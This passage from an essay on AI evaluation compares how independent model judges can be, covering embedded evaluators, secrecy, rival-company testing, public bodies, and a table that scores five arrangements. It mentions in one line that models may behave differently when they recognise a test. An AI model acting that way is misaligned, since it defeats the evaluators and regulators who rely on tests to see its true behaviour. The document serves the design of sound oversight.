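A judge that is more independent of the company can also have less access to the evidence. Before the new arrangements, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. OpenAI, for example, organised outside tests of GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking and deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late and covers too little. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures,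 which outside testers can't see. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in arguing for this because it markets itself as such an evaluator, but the argument is sound. However, this access would make evaluators depend on the company they are assessing for office space, entry and goodwill. A law can require the company to let them in, but staff who resent them can still be slow to answer their questions.

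Expertise is scarce too. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said at a conference in October that reviewers need skills suited to the system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require a copy of the model, which companies guard closely. A scheme like Gujarat's depends on repeat measurements, so this problem would have to be solved first. Solaiman also pointed out that the software around a model can make it much more capable, so an evaluator who tests the model alone may judge the wrong thing.

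Secrecy is harder to settle. Some evidence could help a competitor or a criminal, but a company can give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing finding, and an outsider can't tell which it has done. Sending the full report to a trusted reader helps only to the extent that the reader is independent of the company. OpenAI's committee, for example, sits within the board of the foundation that oversees the company. A regulator bound to confidentiality would be a better choice.

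Rival AI companies have the expertise to evaluate each other's models, but they compete for the same customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than one of Anthropic's Claude models. The threat of retaliation keeps either company from being very unfair, much as it does with Vermeule's tennis players, but it could also make both too lenient. And neither has any reason to question an assumption that the whole industry shares.

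A public body can also have an interest in the result. A government may want its own country's companies to win, or may use their models in its army. The body may also lack staff who understand the newest systems, and the staff it trains can earn far more at the companies they inspect.

### Five arrangements compared

The table shows how five arrangements score against the conditions. In self-grading, an agent judges its own work in the same session. For the other arrangements, the scores are based on the assumption that the developer runs each model judge separately from the system under test.

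| Arrangement | Different lineage | Outside evidence | Beyond the system's control | Appointed and paid by others | Free to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading | No | Only if it runs outside tests | No | No | No |
| Sibling model | No | Depends on the design | Yes | No | No |
| Rival's model | Mostly | Depends on the design | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator chosen by the developer | Yes | Partly; the developer controls access | Yes | Partly; the developer appoints, but need not pay | Partly; the developer can redact |
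| Evaluator appointed by a public body | Yes | Yes, if the law compels access | Yes | Yes | Depends on the law |

The last two rows get a "yes" for lineage because they describe organisations of people. If those people use Claude to read thousands of Claude's conversations, a related model does much of the judging, and the score should fall to "partly". Evaluators should therefore say which models they used.

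A developer that uses a rival's model as the judge, rather than a sibling of the model being judged, still appoints the judge and controls whether the results are published. The rival's model is clearly better for a programmer checking code, who needs a judge with different blind spots and wants to find any faults. If the judge can also run tests that the code's author didn't write, that is probably enough separation.

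A company that tells the public its model is safe needs the separation described in the last row. Until a public body can evaluate the model, an evaluator chosen by the company is much better than none, provided it can disclose what the company refused to show it. An employer who screens applicants falls in between. The employer can use a model unrelated to the ones applicants commonly write with, but an applicant who suspects bias still needs someone outside the company to check for it.
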